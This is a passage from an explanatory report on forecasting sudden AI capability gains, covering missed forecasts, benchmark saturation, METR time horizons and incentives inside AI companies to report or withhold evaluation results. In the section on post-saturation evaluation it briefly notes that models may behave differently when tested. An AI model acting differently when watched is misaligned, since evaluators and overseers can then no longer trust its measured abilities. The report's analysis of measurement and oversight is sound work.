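Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise sharply, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

The researchers then checked the forecasts against larger models that already existed. On MMLU, the method worked with models trained on 4.3 times less computation than the first model to take off, and on a set of school maths problems with 3.9 times less. On two other benchmarks, it worked with only 1.9 and 2.3 times less. If a developer quadruples its training computation every year, that gives about a year's notice in the first two cases and six or seven months in the others. The team also made one real forecast, that Meta's LLaMA 2 series would take off on a hard coding benchmark at about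 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check it because the largest LLaMA 2 model had only 70 billion.

Forecasters can predict scores much further ahead on tasks where models have already begun to improve. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which predicted the model's scores on such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of its computation. However, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite a 2025 finding that only a minority of the curves fitted to task scores extrapolate reliably.

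Patel and colleagues instead fed models an expert's solution and recorded how highly each model rated the expert's next word at every point. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still give many of the right steps high ratings. The team used these ratings to extrapolate accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

Both approaches require someone to choose the task beforehand and supply worked examples. They suit a company that already worries about a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but they do not protect against an ability that nobody thought to test.

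### Abilities that surfaced late

In 2020, GPT-3's developers guessed wrong about what scale could do. Their largest model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a Google model trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed. The published GPT-3 scores gave no sign of this improvement, though a finer measure might have.

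In other cases, the released model already had the ability, but people lacked the right prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues list a form that needs no worked examples as an ability of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper that introduced this form came out in 2022, two years after the original GPT-3.

Addition gives an idea of how much difference such methods can make. With ordinary prompts, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers. But when another team fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps on a "scratchpad", the technique began to help with eight-digit numbers at 40 million parameters. The comparison is rough, because the LaMDA models had been fine-tuned on the task and the two model families differ. Still, a forecaster who had extrapolated from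 model size alone would have overestimated the size needed by a factor of thousands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses addition as its example of a sudden jump and notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

Anyone with access to GPT-3, including many people outside OpenAI, could have discovered step-by-step prompting. This was the second of the four losses, since the ability existed but nobody measured it. Incentives are a poor explanation for the oversight, because OpenAI would have gained from showing customers a more capable product.

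### The MATH contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems from Steinhardt's group, on which the best AI system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). That day, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%.

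The forecasters also expected 57% on MMLU, but the result was 68%. They overestimated progress on a test of image classifiers' resistance to tampering, so they did not underestimate progress on every test. Carelessness does not seem to explain the miss either. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of 2026 MATH scores from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and Minerva's score in 2022 was already around that forecast's 75th percentile.

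Very little evidence was available when the contest opened. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled only two sets of results on MATH, neither of which used chain-of-thought prompting. The reader also cited a precedent, a language benchmark whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Forecasters who had collected such cases could have widened their ranges, even if they had no reason to expect 50% in particular. This miss, too, was mainly due to a lack of measurement. Google's staff must have seen Minerva's score before they published it, but the contest had stopped taking predictions for that year nine months earlier.

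The next year's forecasts were better, except on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the new best score on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU, where OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record with a score far outside their predicted range. Steinhardt had warned them that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because a combination of two published methods should already reach 74.2%.

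The best evidence was private. Someone who took part in both Hypermind's contest and another tournament commented on Steinhardt's post that they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public" and had therefore withdrawn from the MMLU question. Another reader defended such silence, arguing that OpenAI's employees and early testers have a duty to keep its secrets. OpenAI had measured the ability, but confidentiality kept the result from other forecasters, so an incentive did cause this third loss.

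### Forecasts for 2025

Listing only underestimates would misrepresent forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions of what the best results would be at the end of 2025. Most of those with a background in AI were early in their careers, and they expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
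| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The biggest miss was on Cybench, partly because many forecasters wrongly thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that might draw scrutiny over cyberattacks. They made a similar assumption about biological and chemical weapons, where the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks the larger mistake there was to underestimate how much models could help people without expertise.

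The mathematics results of summer 2025 were more predictable than they looked. Google's reasoning model Deep Think did well on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, although no model had done well on the equivalent American contest in March. But an Epoch AI researcher had examined the models' solutions and judged that some models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, already had much of what they needed for many of the problems. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the same researcher wrote that Deep Think had realised that potential. Anyone could have read the failed solutions, which contained the kind of partial progress that Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended measuring.

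Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, overestimated AI progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), Greenblatt wrote in August that a time horizon of eight hours by then had seemed plausible. Even Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later, had a measured horizon of under five hours. Greenblatt had expected companies to get very large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

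In 2025 the time horizon on METR's tasks was doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of 210. But Greenblatt noted that a one-time jump from OpenAI's o3 model could explain the difference. There was not yet enough data to distinguish such a jump from a faster trend, and Greenblatt leaned towards the jump. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. A false alarm of this kind damages a forecaster's credibility and can also make the next forecast too cautious.

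### The misses of early 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though with a very wide margin of error. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would have been enough to reach her median. By early March she considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

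She gave less weight to the 12-hour estimate than to what the model had done. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a C compiler, a task that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra had started from the trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, which pointed to slightly under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case the recent pace really was faster. At one doubling every three and a half months, Greenblatt's later estimate for 2025, five hours would have become about 54 by December. The evidence for that pace was public, and METR had no reason to hide it. But it covered a short period, which was its main weakness, so Cotra gave it less weight than it turned out to deserve. This comes closest to the fourth loss, in which people receive a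 signal and don't fully believe it. Her caution was reasonable before February, though, because the year before, Greenblatt had expected a sharp acceleration that didn't come.

Other forecasters made similar corrections. Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

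In April, Greenblatt reversed course and raised his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how he gave AI agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. With little help, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

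Part of the explanation is that the agents wrote tests for their own programs, fixed whatever failed and tried again, so few mistakes were fatal. Suppose a task requires 30 correct steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 4%. If testing lets it repair nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the task rises to 74%, although the model hasn't changed.

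Greenblatt used public models and an only moderately complex scaffold (the software that organises the agents' work). Others with enough skill and money could have run the same trial, but most users relied on simpler set-ups. He thinks better scaffolding would raise scores on METR's suite somewhat, but that most of the gap comes from the kind of task, because its remaining unsolved tasks are harder for an agent to check. So the suite didn't measure the ability that had grown fastest, which is another example of the second loss.

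In August, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten other predictions she had made in January, two in each of five areas. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her predictions, and several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's olympiad. But video and practical organisation were roughly on schedule, and no AI was close to planning a wedding on its own. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

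### Ignorance and incentives

In seven of these cases, people expected too little: Word in Context, step-by-step prompting, MATH in 2022, MMLU in 2023, the cyber and weapons forecasts for 2025, Cotra's time horizon and Greenblatt's software projects. An incentive clearly kept a warning from forecasters in only one of them, MMLU in 2023. The cyber and weapons forecasts went wrong partly because people expected companies to hide more than they did. Ignorance or caution is enough to explain the other five, because either nobody had tried the right test or the evidence was too weak to justify a bolder forecast.

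One in seven probably underestimates how often incentives matter in general. Most of these abilities, such as mathematics and programming, help to sell a product, so developers had good reason to look for and announce them. Developers have less reason to publicise an ability that would bring regulation or help a rival. Successfully concealed results are also missing from the count, and GPT-4's early result is included only because a forecaster mentioned it in a comment on a blog post.

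A company can also stop measuring a capability for reasons outsiders cannot judge. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April, so the question was never resolved.

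## Benchmark saturation and what it conceals

A test can also stop measuring progress while developers keep running it. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can barely rise even if the models improve. MMLU, a set of exam questions on which forecasters predicted AI scores badly in 2022 and 2023, reached this point soon afterwards. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

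Such a test can make very different models look alike. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, report that Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scores 90.6% on MMLU. Because of the faulty questions, no model could score more than two or three points higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%.

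### Ceilings and floors

The logistic formula behind the capability index shows how quickly a test loses its usefulness. The slope of its curve is a·p(1−p), where p is the chance of a correct answer and a is the question's discrimination, so p barely moves with ability when it is near 0 or 1. Each answer is also partly a matter of luck, with a variance of p(1−p). Statisticians define a question's information about ability as the squared slope divided by this variance:

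information = a²p(1−p)

The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A question that a model gets right half the time provides 0.25a² of information. A question it gets right 98% of the time provides 0.0196a², about one thirteenth as much, so a test at that level needs about thirteen times as many questions to be equally precise.

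The next table applies this to a test of 200 equally hard questions, with a = 1. Each model is 2 units more able than the one before.

| Model | Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.53 |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 0.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.53 |
| 7 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.4 |

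Progress is steady, but the score hardly moves from model 1 to model 2 and then gains 38 points from model 3 to model 4. Someone who follows only the score would wrongly conclude that progress was abrupt.

When scores are near the maximum, a benchmark can miss a real change in the pace of progress. Suppose the pace doubles after model 6, so that model 7 gains 4 units instead of 2. Its expected number of wrong answers out of 200 falls from about 0.5 to less than 0.1. Either version of model 7 would most likely get a perfect score, so the developer could not tell from the score that the pace had changed. This is a failure to measure, the second of the four losses, even though the developer ran the test and reported the result honestly.

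The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The model had also solved the one remaining problem in the set that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The next model can score at most 2.4 points higher, however much better it is at mathematics.

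### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, most of them widely used. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and calculated a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the top five models are almost level, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. The researchers counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old.

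The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root when they calculated the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on a test of 400 questions. With 20 questions in the calculation, the test has an index of 0.86 and counts as highly saturated, but with all 400 the index falls to 0.05. When the researchers used the full number of questions, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the benchmarks' order changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

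The index can also be high when scores are low, for example if five models all score 3%. In that case, the test might become useful again once models improve.

The researchers expected private tests to last longer than public ones, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. They found no meaningful difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation, one of those four would probably be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Secrecy still plausibly offers only limited protection, since a model can also saturate a test by getting better at the task. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

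### The widening range of time horizons

METR's suite has tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours, so it saturates differently from a benchmark with a maximum score. When a model starts to complete the longest tasks, the confidence interval for its time horizon widens, because there are too few failures to estimate its limit precisely.

Even after METR added longer tasks to its suite in January 2026, its interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in February ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. In May, the interval for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

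The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At the pace METR reported in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, that range equals 13 months of progress. A level jump worth a year of progress could therefore fit inside it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, as METR (2026) noted in January, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

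These intervals don't include every source of error. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty about how long people need for each task could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. By contrast, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%.

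The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis, so the long-run pace is much better established than any single model's horizon. But a break in the trend would first appear in the latest one or two models, where the estimates are weakest.

Some models also go unmeasured. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check for cheating. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it has not published a time horizon.

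### The November update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the range with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, the newest models could appear up to one doubling, or 3.6 months, further ahead than they are. Older models mostly fail those tasks and would be less affected, so the error would look like an acceleration.

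Results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The number of useful designs hid this progress because it stayed at zero while the quality of the designs rose. If the next models produce several useful designs, the count will seem to jump, but anyone who followed the ratings will have had some warning. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving on them.

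Results on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal company data to estimate horizons for real work at an 80% success rate. Naam's estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. A change in the pace of progress on METR's tasks could therefore leave much everyday work unaffected, and a sudden improvement in models' judgement might not appear on METR's main chart.

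### The cost of hard tests

Longer tasks are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Thirty tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $720,000. Each attempt would take four working weeks, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the cost but, at the current pace of AI progress, keeps the suite useful for only 3.6 more months. In March, Cotra already suspected that METR might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure the models' true horizons.

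Esposito and Zhang (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. As models improve, fewer experts can write such questions, and each question costs more. Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise ever more steeply. They don't measure the rise, but METR's costs fit the assumption. Questions also lose value when they leak into training data or developers learn to train for a particular format.

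The difficulty is finding someone to pay. Developers, governments, investors and customers all benefit from a good test, but its maker can charge for only part of that benefit. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private maker who collects a share α of the value keeps spending until

α × value of further improvement = cost of further improvement

The best level of spending for society is where the full value equals the cost, but the private maker stops short of it because α is less than 1. Suppose a test would cost $3 million and be worth $10 million in total to the people who used its results, but would earn its maker only $2 million. No private maker would build it without a subsidy.

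A large AI developer could easily afford such a test and would learn from the results. It has less reason to publish the test, because rivals could use it too and their models might score higher than the developer's.

### Which scores developers publish

Developers also decide which results outsiders see. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain looked at the published scores of four leading models and found none for MMLU or for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Saturation is a good reason to drop both tests, but a missing score on any test may mean that the developer never ran it, ran it and kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or thought it irrelevant. Agarwal and Jain could not tell from the public record which of these explanations applied.

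A developer can create the appearance of progress by publishing only its best results. Suppose a new model is no better than the last one, and chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about 2 points on any test. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes the three largest gains will, on average, report an improvement of about 2 points. A developer can also leave out a test on which its model has improved sharply, if that result would attract regulators or help a rival. Even when a developer changes tests without meaning to mislead, an abrupt change becomes harder to find, because analysts need scores on the same test from before and after it.

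### Remedies

The usual remedy is to replace old questions with harder ones. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular updates and rules for retiring a test once it no longer separates the best models. Esposito and Zhang would keep the questions secret but publish the procedures, and use public money to fund what private makers won't. Public money would address the funding shortage, but good questions take time to write, and models keep improving in the meantime.

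Another option is to track a quantity that has no pass mark, which can show changes that a saturated benchmark cannot. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses data that OpenAI published on the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

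However, outsiders can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's code. Lewis's objection about scales also applies, so a line seven times as steep doesn't mean ability is growing seven times as fast. The figures became public only around November, about nine months after the break.

Researchers can also measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the score is a running time, it can keep improving after every participant has succeeded, at least until the program is nearly as fast as the hardware allows. But the pilot covered only one task,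 and each new comparison takes many hours of skilled people's time.

A cheaper option is to get more information out of saturated tests. Two models can both solve a problem, one directly and the other after several wrong turns, and their transcripts record the difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether such differences predict performance on harder problems. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and collected correct solutions to them from models released in the next half-year. An AI judge compared these solutions in pairs with those of the earlier models. The researchers used its verdicts to predict each new model's ability on harder questions, which the judge never saw.

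Across 16 new models and four subjects, this method reduced the mean squared error to less than a fifth of the baseline's, which puts the typical error at a little under half the baseline's. Three other methods, including one that scored transcripts individually, did not clearly beat the baseline. The correct solutions therefore contained information missing from the scores. But the baseline was easy to beat, because it assumed that every new model would be exactly as capable as the average model from the previous half-year. A simple extrapolation of past progress would have been a harder test.

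The method would also be less useful to outsiders than to developers, because companies often don't reveal the reasoning of their closed models. Hiding the models' reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Models may also behave differently when tested, which is a more general problem with testing that transcripts can't remove.

The most worrying result for detecting abrupt change is that the pairwise method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten trials on past mathematics and science data. One failure was in early 2025, when judgements calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models. Those models worked in a new way, so the differences that had separated earlier models were a poor guide to how capable the new ones were.

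## Reporting incentives inside AI companies

A test result becomes a warning only when somebody at the company decides it shows a real change. Anthropic, for instance, judges for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold for accelerating progress. Early evidence of a change is rarely conclusive, so whether people report it depends largely on how sure they want to be before they speak and what happens to them if they are wrong.

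### How sure a company has to be

Let p be the probability that the change is real. If the company declares a threshold crossed and is wrong, it pays a cost F, perhaps through a delayed release and safeguards it didn't need. If it stays silent and the change is real, the cost is M. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM, so declaring pays when

p > F/(F + M)

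If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm (F = 1) and a miss does 10 (M = 10), raising an alarm is justified once the probability of an abrupt change exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. But most of the harm from a miss may fall on people outside the company. If the company bears only a tenth of that harm and all the harm from a false alarm, its own threshold is 50%. Between 9% and 50%, the company keeps quiet about evidence the public would want it to act on, even if everyone there is honest and reads the data correctly.

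Evidence of a rare event often puts its probability in that range. As in the earlier example of a monitor, an alarm that is 16 times as likely in a quarter when a change begins as in other quarters may still be right only about 25% of the time. At that probability, the public would want a declaration, but the company would wait for more evidence. A second, independent test with the same result would raise the probability to 84%. If that test came a quarter later, the time horizon would go through most of a doubling during the wait, at the pace METR reported in November.

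The rule assumes that a declaration prevents the harm. If a rival is about to build the same thing, declaring might prevent only half the harm, which would raise even the public's bar to 17%. The company's F may also be larger than society's, because a customer who leaves for a competitor is a loss only to the company. But a company that fears lawsuits, or whose managers care about strangers, bears more than a tenth of M. Nobody has measured these losses for a real AI company, so the 50% is an illustration.

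### Reports that lean towards the boss

Executives also depend on their staff for the value of p. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows why staff may slant their reports even in a well-run firm. To motivate its workers, a firm has to judge their work, and if that judgement is subjective, workers gain by agreeing with their supervisor.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it, and an employee who can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the employee has an incentive to find out what the boss thinks.

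Suppose an evaluator has to report this quarter's gain in capability and has a test that measures it with an error variance of 1. The manager's impression of the gain has an error variance of 4, and the evaluator has only a hint of that impression, with a further error variance of 1. As a measure of the true gain, the hint has a total error variance of 5, so the best estimate gives five-sixths of the weight to the test and one-sixth to the hint. As a measure of the manager's opinion, the hint has an error variance of 1 and the test has one of 5, so the weights are reversed. If the test shows a gain of 8 points and the hint suggests 2, an honest evaluator reports 7, while one rewarded for matching the manager's opinion reports 3. An analyst who issues a warning for any gain above 6 would issue one after the first report but not after the second.

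The assumption that nobody will learn the truth fits judgements about a model better than it fits benchmark results. A manager can rerun a benchmark, and outsiders will test the model if the company releases it. It is much harder to check a judgement about whether AI tools explain a speed-up in research, or whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon. Some capability thresholds depend on such judgements.

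In the model, staff can also overstate gains. If the manager expects a gain of 14 points, an employee whose honest report would be 9 is rewarded for reporting 13. Leaders of AI companies have often said publicly that progress is very fast, and employees who want to please them may overstate it.

In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide any opinion until the workers have reported, but actual bosses tend to announce theirs. *Why Yes Men* suggests that they do so because they have superiors of their own, who take disagreement between a manager and the manager's staff as a sign of incompetence. Prendergast's remedy is to weaken incentive pay, which makes workers try less hard but gives them less reason to slant their reports.

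Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so yes-men are mainly a problem in governments. This argument is weaker when the harm from a firm's mistakes falls on outsiders rather than the firm itself, or when the first serious mistake leaves no chance to learn from it.

### Safety in the consensus

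Analysts also watch each other. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know, to protect their reputations in the labour market. A manager's mistake is weaker evidence of incompetence when everyone else made it too.

The rule for declaring also applies when an analyst's reputation is at stake. If an analyst would lose four times as much reputation by raising a false alarm alone as by sharing in a general miss, the analyst needs to be 80% sure before speaking.

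When analysts don't report weak evidence, more information can be lost than any one of them holds. Suppose the prior probability of a change is 2%, and each of five analysts has independent evidence that is three times as likely if the change is real as if it isn't. Each analyst alone would put the probability at about 6%, too low to mention. If they pooled their evidence, they would put it at 83%.

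In their model of herding, Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to receive similar information, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able. Ottaviani and Sørensen later showed that herding in the model doesn't require this assumption, except in degenerate cases. The assumption that people act in turn, after seeing what others did, matters more in practice. A company can prevent this by collecting written estimates before anyone discusses them.

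Star researchers may instead have an incentive to speak up. Kim and Ryu argued in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only a subordinate knows how good their information is, defying a superior can make them look talented. If a correct lone warning earns our analyst 3 units of reputation, the confidence they need before warning falls from 80% to 50%.

### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

A threshold fixed in advance should limit this discretion, but the company bound by it usually writes it and can revise it. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of Anthropic's August report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that the company had reworded its risk thresholds in more detail. He thought the new wording on automated AI research was harder to parse but fine. He was more worried about the wording on novel biological weapons,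 because it now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other routes to a weapon.

If a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but looks harmless, Mowshowitz expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. If a model looks dangerous without technically crossing, Mowshowitz expects the developer to act as though it had. Companies would be using their judgement in both cases, and the written rule would have little effect on what they decide. Their decisions may be sensible, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have been good so far. But outsiders can't check a company's judgement the way they can check whether it followed a rule.

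Mowshowitz would demand much stronger reasons for loosening a threshold, especially when a model is waiting for release. A ban on loosening thresholds would work poorly because companies would set lax ones from the start. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but didn't.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest documented case of a company financially penalising criticism comes from OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox described an agreement that the company asked departing employees to sign. According to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake they had already earned), which was probably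 worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, published by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, reports that his refusal put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. A penalty like this is worse than an ordinary penalty for a false alarm, because it applies even when the warning is right.

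Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he hadn't known about the provision and should have. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that, according to papers leaked to Vox, Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing such terms.

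OpenAI backed down within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes a message telling former employees that the company had not cancelled their equity and would not. Quartz reported that OpenAI also said it would drop the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and release former staff from them, except where the promise was mutual.

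In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who go public about risks after other channels have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half the signers stayed anonymous. Jacob Hilton, who signed by name, credited OpenAI for the change but said employees might still fear being fired and sued. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reports that OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. William Saunders, another signer, told the US Senate in written testimony that September that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own (Saunders, 2024).

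### Speaking up since then

Employees who raise concerns are now better protected on paper. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith and tells managers to escalate safety issues promptly. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive such policy of any frontier AI company.

There is little evidence on whether staff trust such policies. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, quotes a few insiders chosen by the campaigners. One unnamed insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how they worked.

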